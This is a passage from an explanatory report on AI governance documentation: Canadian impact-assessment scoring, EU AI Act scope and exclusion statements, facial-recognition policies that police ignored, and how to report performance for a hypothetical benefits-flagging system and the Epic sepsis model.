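Data and impact together account for 107 of the 169 risk points, or 63%, while the question about the decision itself accounts for less than 5%. A system that handles sensitive personal data can therefore score well above one that supports a similar decision with less sensitive data.

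If the mitigation score is below 80% of its maximum, the *current score* equals the raw score. If it is 80% or higher, the tool deducts 15% from the raw score to get the current score. The department then expresses the current score as a percentage of the maximum raw score and uses that percentage to determine the level.

| Level | Impact | Score |
|---|---|---|
| I | Little or none | 0–25% |
| II | Moderate | 26–50% |
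| III | High | 51–75% |
| IV | Very high | 76–100% |

### The benefits case, scored

Suppose the housing-benefit system scores 98 of the 169 risk points. That is 58%, which would place it at level III.

The department needs 80% of the 77 mitigation points to earn the deduction. Since 0.8 × 77 = 61.6, it needs at least 62. Suppose it gets 65, having consulted applicants' groups, created an audit trail and carried out a privacy assessment. The calculation is then:

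- current score: 98 × (1 − 0.15) = 83.3 points
- percentage: 83.3 ÷ 169 = 49.3%

The system drops to level II. The deduction is 15% of the raw score, not 15 percentage points, which would have given 43%. Both calculations put this system in level II, but a system with a raw score of 62% would be at 52.7%, in level III, under the correct method and at 47%, in level II, if 15 percentage points were subtracted.

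The housing-benefit system only narrowly qualifies for the lower level. With 102 risk points instead of 98, its final score would be 51.3% and it would stay at level III. With 100 points, its final score would be 50.3%, which falls between the published bands for levels II and III.

Some requirements would be the same at either level, including the single peer reviewer, the Gender-based Analysis Plus and the explanation for a refused applicant. But level III requires approval from the deputy head, the department's most senior official, and a human must make the final decision. At level II, the Directive allows a system to decide without direct human involvement. The department in this example plans to keep its officers, but after the deduction the Directive would allow it to remove them.

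This is a weakness in the design. An applicant wrongly refused housing benefit may fall behind on rent. An audit trail may make a wrong refusal less likely or easier to correct, but it does not make the harm less serious. The deduction still lowers the *impact* level, and with it the requirement for one of the main safeguards against wrong refusals.

The threshold also produces odd results. A department gets the full deduction with 62 mitigation points but none with 61. It could even qualify without scoring any points for consultations, because the other mitigation questions are worth up to 67 points.

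One argument for the deduction is that it gives departments a reason to adopt safeguards early, when changing a system is cheaper. Without it, careful departments would end up at the same level as careless ones. The 15% deduction is also modest, since only systems fairly near the bottom of a band can change level. A level III system can drop to level II only if its raw score is below about 60%.

The treatment of missing information is harder to defend. Under the tool's instructions, departments choose the lowest-scoring option when they don't know an answer. This is cautious for mitigation questions, because a department gets no credit for a safeguard it can't confirm, but it can understate the risk on risk questions. If the supplier won't say whether the model keeps learning after launch, the department records less risk than if it knew that the model did. In the benefits case, four missing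 points would be enough for a level III system to be rated at a lower level.

The department fills in the questionnaire itself, so outside scrutiny is important. It must complete the assessment at the start of the design phase and again before launch, to check that the answers match the system it built. It then publishes the final version in English and French on the government's Open Government Portal, where anyone can read the answers. It must review the assessment on a schedule and whenever the system's functions or scope change. Even if the department adds safeguards, only a new assessment can lower the level.

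One published result shows how few duties an assessment can lead to. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for a system that helps manage employment insurance work give a raw score of 30 and a mitigation score of 29, based on an older version of the tool. No deduction applied, so the current score was also 30. This put the system at level I, which at the time required no peer review, no Gender-based Analysis Plus and no notice to clients. That may have been reasonable for a system that helps to organise a queue. But if the answers were too optimistic, they would also have removed the requirement for an independent reviewer who might have questioned them. The 2024 draft improves this slightly by requiring notice and an assistant deputy minister's approval at level I, but it still doesn't require peer review.

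### Medical devices

Health Canada, the federal health department, licenses medical devices. Its guidance on devices that use machine learning is closer to the EU's instructions for use because it is addressed to the manufacturer.

This guidance first appeared in February 2025. The government's catalogue gives that date for the 28-page French edition, Health Canada's *Lignes directrices préalables à la mise en marché pour les instruments médicaux* (2025). Fasken's *Pre-Market Considerations for Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) gives 5 February 2025. BLG's *Health Canada's evolving regulatory framework for machine learning-enabled medical devices* (2025) also gives February 2025 and dates a draft to August 2023. Chen (2026), in *Health Canada Machine Learning Medical Device (MLMD) Guidance 2026*, gives 1 April 2026, which could at most refer to a later revision.

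The guidance describes what a manufacturer should submit to show that a device is safe and effective. As under the EU's device rules, the manufacturer should state the intended use, patients and users, and any contraindications. The instructions have to present this information, and the device's limits, in a form that clinicians can use.

Manufacturers should also plan how they will monitor performance once the device is in use. A sepsis model that performed well in trials may do worse in a hospital that records blood tests differently, and the clinicians using it may not notice. The guidance also covers changes the manufacturer plans in advance, such as retraining.

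Health Canada and the American and British device regulators published joint guiding principles on transparency for machine learning-enabled devices in June 2024. The principles treat transparency as communication that depends on who needs the information, when they need it and where they will see it. A manufacturer could follow them by displaying a warning about an untested patient group next to the risk score, instead of leaving it in the manual. The principles also recommend telling users about known biases and gaps in the evidence.

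Neither document is law. RegDesk's *Health Canada Pre-market Guidance for ML-enabled Medical Devices* (2025) notes that the guidance is non-binding and creates no new obligations. The binding rules are in Canada's Medical Devices Regulations, and a manufacturer can try to meet them without following the guidance. It still has to persuade Health Canada, which wrote the guidance, so few manufacturers are likely to ignore it.

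### Banks and generative AI

Guideline E-23 on model risk management applies to federally supervised banks and insurers. Their supervisor, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), issued it, and the revised version applies from 1 May 2027. Model risk is the risk of harm from a faulty model or from misusing a sound one. The guideline covers AI and older statistical models, including those bought from suppliers. OSFI expects institutions to keep an inventory of their models, rate the risk of each, have someone independent review them, and monitor them until they are retired. A bank would therefore need to record a credit-scoring model's purpose and limits, even if the supplier had provided little information. These records are for the bank and OSFI, and the guideline does not require the bank to show them to borrowers.

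In September 2023, the federal government issued a voluntary code of conduct for generative AI (systems that produce text, images or other content), meant to serve until Parliament passed formal regulation. Companies that sign it commit to measures on safety, fairness, transparency, human oversight and other matters. Developers also agree to give businesses that build on their systems guidance on appropriate use. This is close to a duty to supply instructions, but it covers only the companies that signed, and the code sets no penalty for breaking it. The proposed act lapsed in 2025, so the code is now the main federal text on this subject for private developers.

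### The EU and Canada compared

Article 13 of the EU Act requires the supplier to inform its customer, while the Canadian Directive requires the government department to inform the public. The department must publish its answers to the risk questions and at least a summary of any peer review it needed, but the Directive does not oblige the supplier to tell the department when the system fails. The EU Act will entitle an authority to that information. Public access is less complete in the EU. Article 13 does not require publication, although the Act as adopted in 2024 requires providers to enter most high-risk systems in a largely public EU database, in many cases with their instructions.

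The Canadian and EU approaches could work well together. A Canadian department can write the Article 13 list into its purchase contract and use the supplier's answers to complete its impact assessment. It would then have to answer fewer risk questions with "unknown". An EU authority could publish a short account of its system in the style of the Canadian assessment, even where the law does not require one.

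| | EU AI Act | Canadian Directive | Health Canada guidance | Guideline E-23 | Voluntary code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes | Provider | Federal department using the system | Device manufacturer | Bank or insurer | Companies that sign |
| Who reads | Deployer; regulators | Public, applicants, peer reviewers, Treasury Board Secretariat | Health Canada; clinicians and patients | The institution's own staff; OSFI | Businesses using or building on the system; the public |
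| What is public | A database entry for most high-risk systems, often with the instructions | Impact assessment, peer review or summary, information on effectiveness | Labelling and instructions that accompany the device; not the full application | No publication required | Whatever signatories publish under the code |
| What is binding | The Act; high-risk duties start in December 2027 or August 2028 | The Directive, on about 97 federal institutions | The Medical Devices Regulations, not the guidance | Supervisory expectations, not a statute | Nothing in law |

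## Writing the scope statement and the list of excluded uses

A scope statement describes for the deployer the task, users, people, setting and inputs the provider designed the system for. The list of excluded uses contains the uses the provider has ruled out. It helps to write both before the performance figures, because an error rate only holds for the task, people and inputs it was measured on.

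### A weak statement and a strong one

For the system in the benefits case, the software company could write:

> Our advanced AI helps benefits teams process claims faster and reduce error and fraud.

A strong statement would be longer. The details here are as invented as the rest of the case:

> Version 3.2 flags new housing-benefit applications that are likely to contain an error that would change the decision or the amount paid. A flag is a reason for an officer to check the application, not to refuse, reduce or delay a payment. The users are benefits officers who have completed our half-day course and can dismiss a flag without a manager's approval. They use the system before the first decision on a claim, not to review claims already in payment. The people affected are adults who apply to this authority for housing benefit. For self-employed applicants, 15% of flags are correct, against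 35% for everyone else. The system accepts the authority's online form, 2026 edition, completed in English with every mandatory field filled in. It applies the benefit rates in force from April 2026 to March 2027. Before switching the system on, the authority must disconnect the flags from its payment software, turn on logging and have enough officers to check about 16 flagged applications each working day.

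The company can get from the weak version to the strong one in eight steps:

1. Name the task and the decision that the output may inform. The weak version mentions fraud, so an officer could read a flag as a sign of dishonesty. But an applicant who mistypes the rent also makes a material error. The strong version limits the system to finding errors and the decision to whether an officer should check.
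2. Name the users. "Benefits teams" could include temporary staff and fraud investigators. The strong version also requires that officers can dismiss a flag themselves, since an officer who needs permission to disagree with the software will probably do so less often.
3. Name the people affected. The weak version leaves applicants out, and with them the lower precision for the self-employed.
4. Describe the setting. A false flag on a new claim may delay a payment. On a claim already in payment, it could interrupt money that someone is using for rent.
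5. List the permitted inputs. The edition of the form matters because a reworded question can change the answers the model receives.
6. State the language and place. Rents and local rules differ between authorities, so results from one may not hold in another.
7. Give the software version and the period it covers. The company retrains the model each April, and the statement needs a new check at the same time.
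8. State the preconditions, which are whatever the deployer must have in place before first use. The figure of 16 checks a day comes from 4,000 flags spread over about 250 working days. An authority that cannot spare the staff should find this out before it buys.

The strong version also drops "advanced" and "faster". Neither word helps an officer decide whether a particular use is acceptable.

The company can test the wording by giving a few officers the statement and asking them to sort ten sample situations into those inside the scope and those outside it. If the officers disagree about a situation, the statement probably needs another sentence.

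### Limits as measurable conditions

Engineers who build automated vehicles state limits more strictly, in an *operational design domain*. The engineering body SAE International defines this in its standard J3016 as the conditions under which a driving automation system is designed to function, which can include weather, geography, time of day and road features. For example, the first version of UN Regulation 157 limited automated lane keeping systems to 60 km/h and to roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between opposing lanes.

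Each of these conditions is either true or false at a given moment. The vehicle can check many of them itself, and the regulation requires the system to prompt the driver to take over when the conditions no longer hold.

A benefits manual is also better when its terms can be checked. It could replace "adequate staffing", which nobody can show an authority has breached, with "no flagged application waits more than five working days", which the authority can measure. It could also replace the vague "standard applications" with "2026 edition, in English, no empty mandatory fields", a rule that software can apply to each form.

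Software can read the edition of a form, but it cannot detect that an officer is treating a flag as proof of fraud. A scope statement therefore needs both measurable conditions and plain instructions about what the output means.

### Three reasons to exclude a use

A provider may exclude a use because nobody has tested it, because the provider knows it is unsafe, or because a law or contract forbids it. The deployer needs to know which reason applies, because it determines what should happen when someone asks for an exception. Many manuals would label all three cases "not recommended", which leaves out the reason.

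| Reason | Benefits case | Suitable wording | Response to a request for an exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untested | Scanned paper forms | "We have not tested scanned forms and do not know how often flags on them are wrong" | Run a test, then extend the scope or keep the exclusion |
| Known to be unsafe | Refusing a claim on the flag alone | "Do not refuse a claim because of a flag. Seven in ten flagged applications contain no material error" | Say no, unless a new version removes the danger |
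| Forbidden | Passing flags to landlords | "Clause 9 of the contract prohibits sharing flags outside the authority" | Send the request to the lawyers; test results make no difference |

The scope statement should describe an untested use as untested. If the company calls scanned forms "unsafe" and an authority then tries them without trouble, its officers have a reason to doubt the next warning. A test also needs enough forms to estimate how many errors the system catches. At the usual error rate of 5%, 500 scanned forms would contain only about 25 material errors. If the system caught 15 of them, its measured detection rate would be 60%, the same as for online forms, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 41% to 77%. Narrowing this range to roughly ten percentage points either way would take about 1,850 forms. During the test, the authority should hide the flags from the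 officers deciding the claims, so that an unproven system doesn't affect anyone's rent.

An exclusion for a known danger should describe the harm and, if possible, its size. For example, if the authority refused every flagged claim, it would wrongly penalise 2,800 applicants a year. A manager's approval would shift responsibility for those refusals without reducing the number of wrong ones, so managers should not be able to allow exceptions to this exclusion.

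If a rule forbids the use, the manual should name the rule and the person who can answer questions about it. The parties can renegotiate a contract term, but they can't agree to set aside data protection law.

A use may be excluded for several reasons. Suppose the authority wants to use the score for disability benefit. The company built and tested the model on housing-benefit applications, so it is untested for disability benefit. The licence may also cover only housing benefit, and the authority may lack a legal basis for reusing the data. The manual should list all these reasons, because a successful test would remove only the first.

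No list can cover every bad use. The most useful entries are uses that a sensible person might try, such as the intensive-care use that came up only when Sendak and colleagues' team discussed workflow. The provider can look for such uses by reading support requests and buyers' questions and by spending a morning with the officers. The manual can state that any other use not described in the scope statement is out of scope until the provider confirms otherwise in writing.

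### Keeping the sales material consistent

In the EU, a scope statement also affects which legal duties apply, because a system's intended purpose helps determine whether it is high-risk. Paragraphs 10 to 14 of the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, published on 19 May 2026, explain how the Commission would interpret that purpose.

Paragraph 10 repeats the Act's definition of intended purpose. Under paragraph 11, providers should describe the system's functions and intended use without ambiguity about its scope. Paragraph 12 applies this to products with many uses. If a provider presents a system as broadly applicable and does not consistently limit its application or exclude high-risk uses, the Commission will treat the intended purpose as including those uses, so the system counts as high-risk.

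A bare disclaimer does not prevent this. For example, a general "document assistant" might have terms of service that exclude decisions about public benefits, while a demonstration on its website shows a benefits office using it to sort claims. The exclusion would fail under paragraph 12 because the provider's demonstration promotes a use that its terms rule out. Limits have to be clear, concrete and coherent across all the materials, including contracts, usage policies and technical documentation. Gowling WLG's *EU AI Act Commission publishes draft guidelines on identifying high-risk AI systems* gives businesses the same advice and adds that the provider of a multi-purpose system must describe the system's various uses.

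The simplest way to comply is to keep one approved text of the scope and exclusions and have everyone, including the sales team, copy from it. Someone should also check demonstrations and customer stories, because these can promote an excluded use without mentioning it.

Paragraph 13 leaves the classification to the provider, under the supervision of national authorities. The company in the benefits case could not avoid the high-risk category just by writing that an officer checks every flag. Addleshaw Goddard's *EU AI Act draft Commission guidelines classification high risk AI systems* reports that, under the draft, human involvement does not affect classification because it does not change the system's purpose. The Act exempts some systems that would otherwise be high-risk, but Osborne Clarke's *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026) warns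 that this exemption could be narrower than many providers expect.

Makers of general-purpose products can reasonably object that they can't foresee everything customers will do with a text assistant, which can summarise a benefit claim, a CV or a poem. Under paragraph 12, a maker could take on the Act's most extensive duties because of a use it neither designed nor wanted. It might respond by excluding every high-risk use in the Act, which would also shut out careful customers. The draft also seems inconsistent, because paragraph 10 places foreseeable misuse outside the intended purpose by definition, while under paragraph 12 the foreseeability of a high-risk use helps to bring that use within it.

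The Commission reasons that a provider can't control every customer but chooses how to describe and advertise its product. The Act's definition takes those choices into account. If one line in the terms of service were enough to exclude a use, a company could sell a product for any purpose and leave its customers to deal with the consequences.

The two paragraphs are compatible if foreseeability matters only when the provider has failed to set consistent limits. On that reading, the maker of a text assistant can exclude the use effectively if it does so in concrete terms and stops advertising it. The Commission has the better argument about contradictory marketing. Its position is less clear when a provider's materials are consistent but the provider knows that customers ignore them, because paragraphs 10 to 14 do not address this case.

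The text is still a draft. The consultation ran until 23 July 2026, and Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* reports that the European Commission planned to adopt the final version by the end of the year. In early December, the Commission's page still offered only the May draft. The final guidelines will not be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. National regulators will probably still start from them.

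### When a deployer changes the purpose

A deployer that goes beyond the scope statement can become responsible for much more than its own use. Article 25 of the Act, reprinted in Springlex's *Article 25 Responsibilities along the AI value chain*, can turn a distributor, importer, deployer or other third party into a provider. Paragraph 14 of the draft guidelines summarises the three ways this can happen:

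- it puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market or in service, although a contract can allocate the duties differently;
- it substantially modifies a high-risk system, which remains high-risk;
- it changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, so that the system becomes high-risk.

Suppose the authority buys the document assistant from a maker that has consistently excluded benefits decisions, and then uses it to judge who is eligible for housing benefit. This changes the system's purpose, so the authority becomes the provider of a high-risk system. It must then produce the technical file and the instructions for use, even though it did not build the software.

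The disability-benefit example is harder. If the flagging system is already high-risk, the rule on changing the purpose of systems that are not high-risk does not apply. The authority could still become a provider through a substantial modification, which under the Act includes a change to the system that alters the purpose for which the provider assessed it. Retraining the model on disability claims would probably qualify. It is less clear whether only sending different forms to the same software counts as changing the system.

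The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a think-tank report, notes that they also cover substantial modification, and that AI systems change frequently. Until the guidelines appear, an authority would be wise to get the provider's written agreement before using the system for another benefit.

A clear exclusion can also reduce the help a deployer gets. Under Article 25(2) of the Act as adopted in 2024, the original provider must give the new provider the necessary information and reasonable technical access. But it doesn't have to hand over its documentation if it clearly specified that its system was not to be turned into a high-risk one. The authority with the document assistant might therefore have to write a technical file without the original provider's test reports.

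A single officer who refuses a claim because the system flagged it has probably broken the instructions without changing the system's purpose. If the authority makes this its normal practice, there is a much stronger argument that it has changed the purpose.

### A written exclusion that police ignored

Police use of facial recognition in the United States shows that a written exclusion may achieve little by itself. The software compares a photograph, often from a surveillance camera, with a database of faces and returns possible matches. Many departments allow officers to treat a match as a lead but not as sufficient grounds for an arrest.

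*Arrested by AI* (The Washington Post, 2025) identified 75 police departments that used facial recognition. Forty supplied records of cases that led to arrests, and 23 of those kept enough detail to show whether officers had looked for other evidence. Fifteen of the 23, in 12 states, had arrested people without any independent evidence connecting them to the crime, in most cases against their own policies.

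The breaches happened in many places and were not the work of one careless detective. But these 23 departments are not a random sample, so the result does not mean that two-thirds of all American police forces break the rule. It also does not show how often officers in the 15 departments followed the rule.

After an assault on a security guard near St. Louis, a detective searched a database of mug shots with a still from a blurry video of a man whose hood and surgical mask partly covered his face. The city's policy warned that results were "nonscientific" and "should not be used as the sole basis for any decision". The software's user manual stated that an image "needs to be high quality" to produce accurate candidates. The software returned names anyway, and police built a case against one of the people listed, Christopher Gatlin. He needed more than two years to clear his name.

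The detectives could say they had not relied on the match alone, because the victim had picked Gatlin's photograph from a line-up. But the victim had a brain injury, remembered little, and had first put Gatlin's picture on the discard pile. A judge later excluded the identification because the detectives had steered the victim.

A common weakness of the "sole basis" wording is that police can satisfy it with checks that aren't independent of the software. The software looks for a face that resembles the suspect's, so a witness who sees that face among less similar ones is likely to choose it. ACLU of Georgia's *More than a dozen wrongful arrests due to police reliance* links at least seven wrongful arrests to such line-ups. In other cases, the only confirmation came from an officer who compared the two pictures after seeing the match. Fortune's *Police continue to use facial recognition software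 despite evidence of racial bias* (2025) notes that police failed to check alibis in six of the eight wrongful arrests that the Post examined.

Similar cases have continued to appear. By June 2026, more than a dozen wrongful arrests had been linked to the technology, according to CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition*. That man's lawsuit, *Dillon v City of Jacksonville Beach Complaint* (ACLU of Florida, 2026), alleges that the warrant application left out the low quality of the image and licence-plate data suggesting that his vehicles were elsewhere. In September, *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom* (Payne, 2026) described another wrongful arrest, by the Jacksonville sheriff's officers. According to a complaint quoted in Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police*,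 a Nevada officer testified that a match required corroboration and that he had none.

Putting a warning next to the output does not guarantee that users will follow it. Police in Cleveland used a facial recognition match from Clearview AI to obtain a search warrant. The company explicitly states that its results are inadmissible in court, according to Biometric Update's *Judge throws out Clearview facial recognition match in US murder case*, and ACLU of Ohio's *ACLU Ohio files amicus brief raising concerns about use facial recognition technology* says the search results themselves include a disclaimer about reliability. The trial judge threw out the evidence, and prosecutors appealed.

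A model policy from the Kentucky Justice and Public Safety Cabinet lists the permitted uses, then states that a match is not a positive identification and does not establish probable cause for an arrest or a search warrant. This wording is clearer than "sole basis" because it names the decisions that a match cannot support.

But Kentucky also shows that good wording has limits. The Post found four arrests in Florence made without independent corroboration. *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (ID Tech, 2026) reports that in November 2026 a federal judge let another man's lawsuit against a Florence detective go ahead. The judge wrote that the Constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". According to the complaint, the department's policy already treated matches only as leads. The detective denies wrongdoing,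 and the court has not yet decided whether he is liable.

The benefits manual would have the same loophole as "sole basis" if it only forbade refusing a claim "on the flag alone". An officer could note that the form also looked suspicious, even though the flag may have created that impression. A better rule is "Refuse a claim only for an error that you have confirmed with a document or with the applicant, and name that error in the decision." Detroit's settlement with Robert Williams, another wrongly arrested man, similarly requires officers to collect independent evidence before they seek an arrest warrant.

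### Limits in writing and limits in software

The St. Louis manual had the right condition on image quality, but the software accepted a photograph that didn't meet it. An input check could have rejected the photograph before any name appeared. Similar controls can support several of the exclusions in the benefits case.

| Written limit | Technical control | How someone could get round it |
|---|---|---|
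| 2026 online form only | The system rejects other files | An officer retypes a paper form into the online one |
| Trained officers only | The authority issues accounts after the course | Officers share a login |
| Housing benefit only | The system accepts only housing-benefit case numbers and does not export scores | An officer copies the flag into another file by hand |
| No refusal without a confirmed error | The decision screen requires a named error and a supporting document | An officer attaches any document to clear the screen |

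The main advantage of a technical control is that it works even when staff are too busy to consult the manual. An officer can also break a written rule by forgetting it, but bypassing a technical control takes a deliberate act, which may leave a trace in the logs.

Technical controls can also cause problems. If police set an image check too strictly, they lose useful leads, and if it is too loose, blurry pictures still get through. Rejecting an input can also falsely reassure staff. Suppose that 3,000 of next year's 40,000 applications arrive as scanned paper forms and the system rejects them all. At the usual rate, about 150 of them contain a material error. If the officer's screen shows only that there is no flag, the officer may assume that the system found nothing wrong. The screen should show "not assessed", and the authority needs another way to choose which of these forms to check.

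The provider can build controls only into its own product. It can stop exporting scores, but if the authority has connected its payment software to the flags, only the authority can disconnect it. The manual should therefore state who must set up each control and how to test that it works.

The EU's machinery directive ranked removing a danger by design above warning about it, and the same order makes sense here. If software can measure a condition and a breach could seriously harm someone, the limit belongs in the software as well as in the manual. An exclusion that depends on what an officer believes a flag means has to remain a written rule, supported by training and regular checks. For example, the authority could read the files on the month's refusals of flagged claims to check whether the document attached to each one shows the error.

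## Stating performance and foreseeable failure conditions

Once a provider has settled what its system is for, it has to state how well the system works and when it is likely to fail. Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires both but largely lets the provider choose which figures to report.

### Why a single accuracy figure misleads

In machine learning, accuracy is the share of predictions that are correct, which makes it a poor guide to how well a system detects something rare. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch et al., 2026) gives the example of a skin cancer app with a claimed accuracy of 99.8%. Melanoma is so rare in the general population that an app could score about as high by always answering "no melanoma".

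The benefits system has the same problem. Its accuracy is 91%, while software that flagged nothing would score 95%. Accuracy treats a false flag and a missed error as equally bad, so the 2,800 false flags count for more than the 1,200 errors caught. An authority that buys the system presumably thinks a missed error is worse than a false flag, since it pays officers to check 4,000 flags.

A real system can also be right in most visits and still miss most of the patients it is meant to find. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) examined a hospital sepsis alert over 145,885 visits to two emergency departments in Houston. The alert caught 550 of 3,730 sepsis cases (14.7%), counting only alerts followed by sepsis within six hours. The paper's counts imply that the alert was right in 93% of visits, while an alert that never went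 off would have been right in 97%. Of the patients without an alert, 97.7% did not have sepsis, which might reassure a buyer, but a simulated alert that went off at random scored 98% on the same measure.

"Accuracy" has a wider meaning in the Act. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to reach an "appropriate level of accuracy", and the European Commission has told the standards bodies that this means the ability to perform the task the system was designed for. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) adds that Article 15 refers to accuracy "metrics" in the plural. A provider can therefore choose measures that suit the task, and should do so for rare events.

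Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues divide the work into four choices: which measures to use, how to balance them, which data to test on and what result is good enough. All four involve judgements about which mistakes matter most. The researchers expect the coming standards to set out procedures and leave those judgements to providers. If so, deployers will depend on the manual to learn how the provider made those judgements.

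### A performance statement a deployer can use

The software company could replace "accuracy: 91%" with a statement like this one, which is invented:

> We tested version 3.2 on 4,000 complete online applications made to this authority from April 2025 to March 2026. Two officers who could not see the flags checked every application. The system flagged 120 of the 200 applications that contained a material error (60%; probable range 53% to 67%). It also flagged 280 of the 3,800 applications without a material error, so 30% of its 400 flags were correct (probable range 26% to 35%). These results are for a flagging score of 70 or more. We have not tested the system on applications made under the 2026–27 benefit rates.

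The statement gives counts as well as percentages because precision depends on how common errors are. Suppose only 2.5% of a second authority's 40,000 applications contain errors. The same system would catch 600 of the 1,000 errors and raise about 2,870 false flags, so precision would fall from 30% to 17%. The second authority can calculate this only if the manual gives the sensitivity (60%) and the share of correct applications that the system wrongly flags (7.4%).

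The authority can use the description of the test population to judge how closely the tested applications resemble its own. The description should also include how the testers decided which applications contained errors. If the officers had seen the flags, they might have searched flagged applications harder and found more errors in them, which would have made the system look better than it is.

The threshold is the score at which the system raises a flag. Lowering it catches more errors but creates more work. For example, lowering it to 50 might produce 7,500 flags a year, of which 1,500 are correct. Sensitivity would rise to 75% and precision would fall to 20%. The authority would find 300 more errors but do 3,500 more checks, or almost 12 for each extra error. The manual should give results for several thresholds and state who may change the setting.

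The probable ranges are 95% confidence intervals. If the company repeated the test many times on fresh samples, about 95% of the resulting intervals would contain the true rate. The intervals allow for chance in the selection of applications, but not for new benefit rules or a different authority, so the statement also has to give the test conditions.

### Results for separate groups

Suppose the company now analyses a full year of applications and separates self-employed applicants, who are a quarter of the total, from the rest. The new figures replace the precision figures of 15% and 35% in its earlier scope statement. In both groups, 5% of applications contain a material error, and the system catches 60% of those errors.

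| | Self-employed | Everyone else | All |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Applications | 10,000 | 30,000 | 40,000 |
| Applications with a material error | 500 | 1,500 | 2,000 |
| Errors flagged | 300 | 900 | 1,200 |
| Correct applications flagged by mistake | 1,330 | 1,470 | 2,800 |
| Share of correct applications flagged by mistake | 14.0% | 5.2% | 7.4% |
| Precision | 18% | 38% | 30% |

The overall false-flag rate is 7.4%, but self-employed people who fill in the form correctly are 2.7 times as likely to face a needless check as other applicants who do so. The self-employed receive almost half of all false flags. Their error rate is no higher than that of other applicants, so it can't explain the difference. The model may be treating income that varies from month to month as an error on the form. Sensitivity would not reveal the problem, because it is 60% for both groups.

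The company's smaller test of 4,000 applications would have been large enough to show the difference in false flags. With the same rates, the plausible range for the false-flag rate would be about 12% to 16% for the self-employed and 4% to 6% for everyone else. But that test would contain only 50 errors by self-employed applicants, so the system's sensitivity for that group could plausibly be from 46% to 72%. It helps to print the number of cases beside each group's result.

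*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) found that a newer version of the sepsis alert performed very differently across age groups. Among patients without sepsis, the model wrongly flagged about 32% of those over 69 and less than 1% of those under 34. But it caught only 35% of sepsis cases in the younger group, compared with 67% in the older one. The 35% figure is uncertain because it is based on just 54 cases, but a hospital would still want to know that a low score offers little reassurance about a young patient.

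An organisation may keep using a system after finding that its results differ between groups. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses a machine learning model to flag possible fraud in requests for advance payments of Universal Credit, a benefit for people on low incomes or out of work. The UK National Audit Office's *DWP begins to make headway tackling benefit fraud and error* reports that the model was about three times as effective as random selection but referred too many older claimants and non-UK nationals for review. DWP decided to keep it. Its published assessment, *Universal Credit Advances Model*, weighed the statistics alongside the scale of fraud, the safeguards and the effect on payment times. People can dispute that decision only because DWP published the group results.

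Some providers will need to compare results across groups by hand. Narayanan (2025), in *Designing for Ethical AI*, used hiring data to test eight tools that automate model building and found that very few had displays for this comparison.

### The Epic sepsis model

The alert in Houston was the first version of the Epic Sepsis Model. The model shows how far a developer's figures can differ from a customer's results. Its developer, Epic Systems, supplies electronic record software to many American hospitals. Hundreds of them had the model when Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on past records from the University of Michigan's hospitals. The records covered 38,455 stays by 27,697 adults between December 2018 and October 2019, and sepsis occurred in 2,552 of those stays (7%).

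Their main measure was the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with the condition than to a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but Wong, Otles and colleagues found 0.63. At an alert threshold of 6, the model raised alerts in 18% of stays but missed 1,709 patients with sepsis, or 67%. Only about 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. It identified 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, the group an early warning could have helped most.

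Much of the gap came from differing definitions of sepsis. According to University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic had used billing codes to identify sepsis and dated its onset from the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to that of US health agencies and excluded scores produced after a clinician had acted. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but that its definition was not clinically meaningful. A hospital could not have learned from Epic's figure whether the tool would warn doctors before they noticed sepsis themselves.

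Later studies of the first version found the same problem with timing. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes a test on 77,000 adults. The model ranked patients correctly 87% of the time when the researchers counted predictions from the whole stay, 62% when they counted only those made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and 53% when they counted only those made before anyone had ordered a blood culture, a test doctors order when they already suspect infection. In Houston, counting the whole hospital visit instead of six hours raised precision from 7.6% to 31.4%, but half the correct alerts came after sepsis had begun.

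The results also varied between hospitals. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) combined results for the first version from 11 sites. The average AUROC was 0.65, with individual sites' values ranging from 0.54 to 0.72.

Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can adjust using their own past records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four American health systems that had made this adjustment. The AUROC was between 0.82 and 0.92, close to or above Epic's own figures of 0.83 to 0.86, and the new version outperformed the old one at every site. The 2021 results therefore no longer fairly describe the current product.

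But sites still differed widely. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, one site had to set the alert score at 14 and another at 37. At those settings, between 13% and 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. If a manual recommended one score for every hospital, some hospitals would have far more false alerts, or far more missed cases, than they expected.

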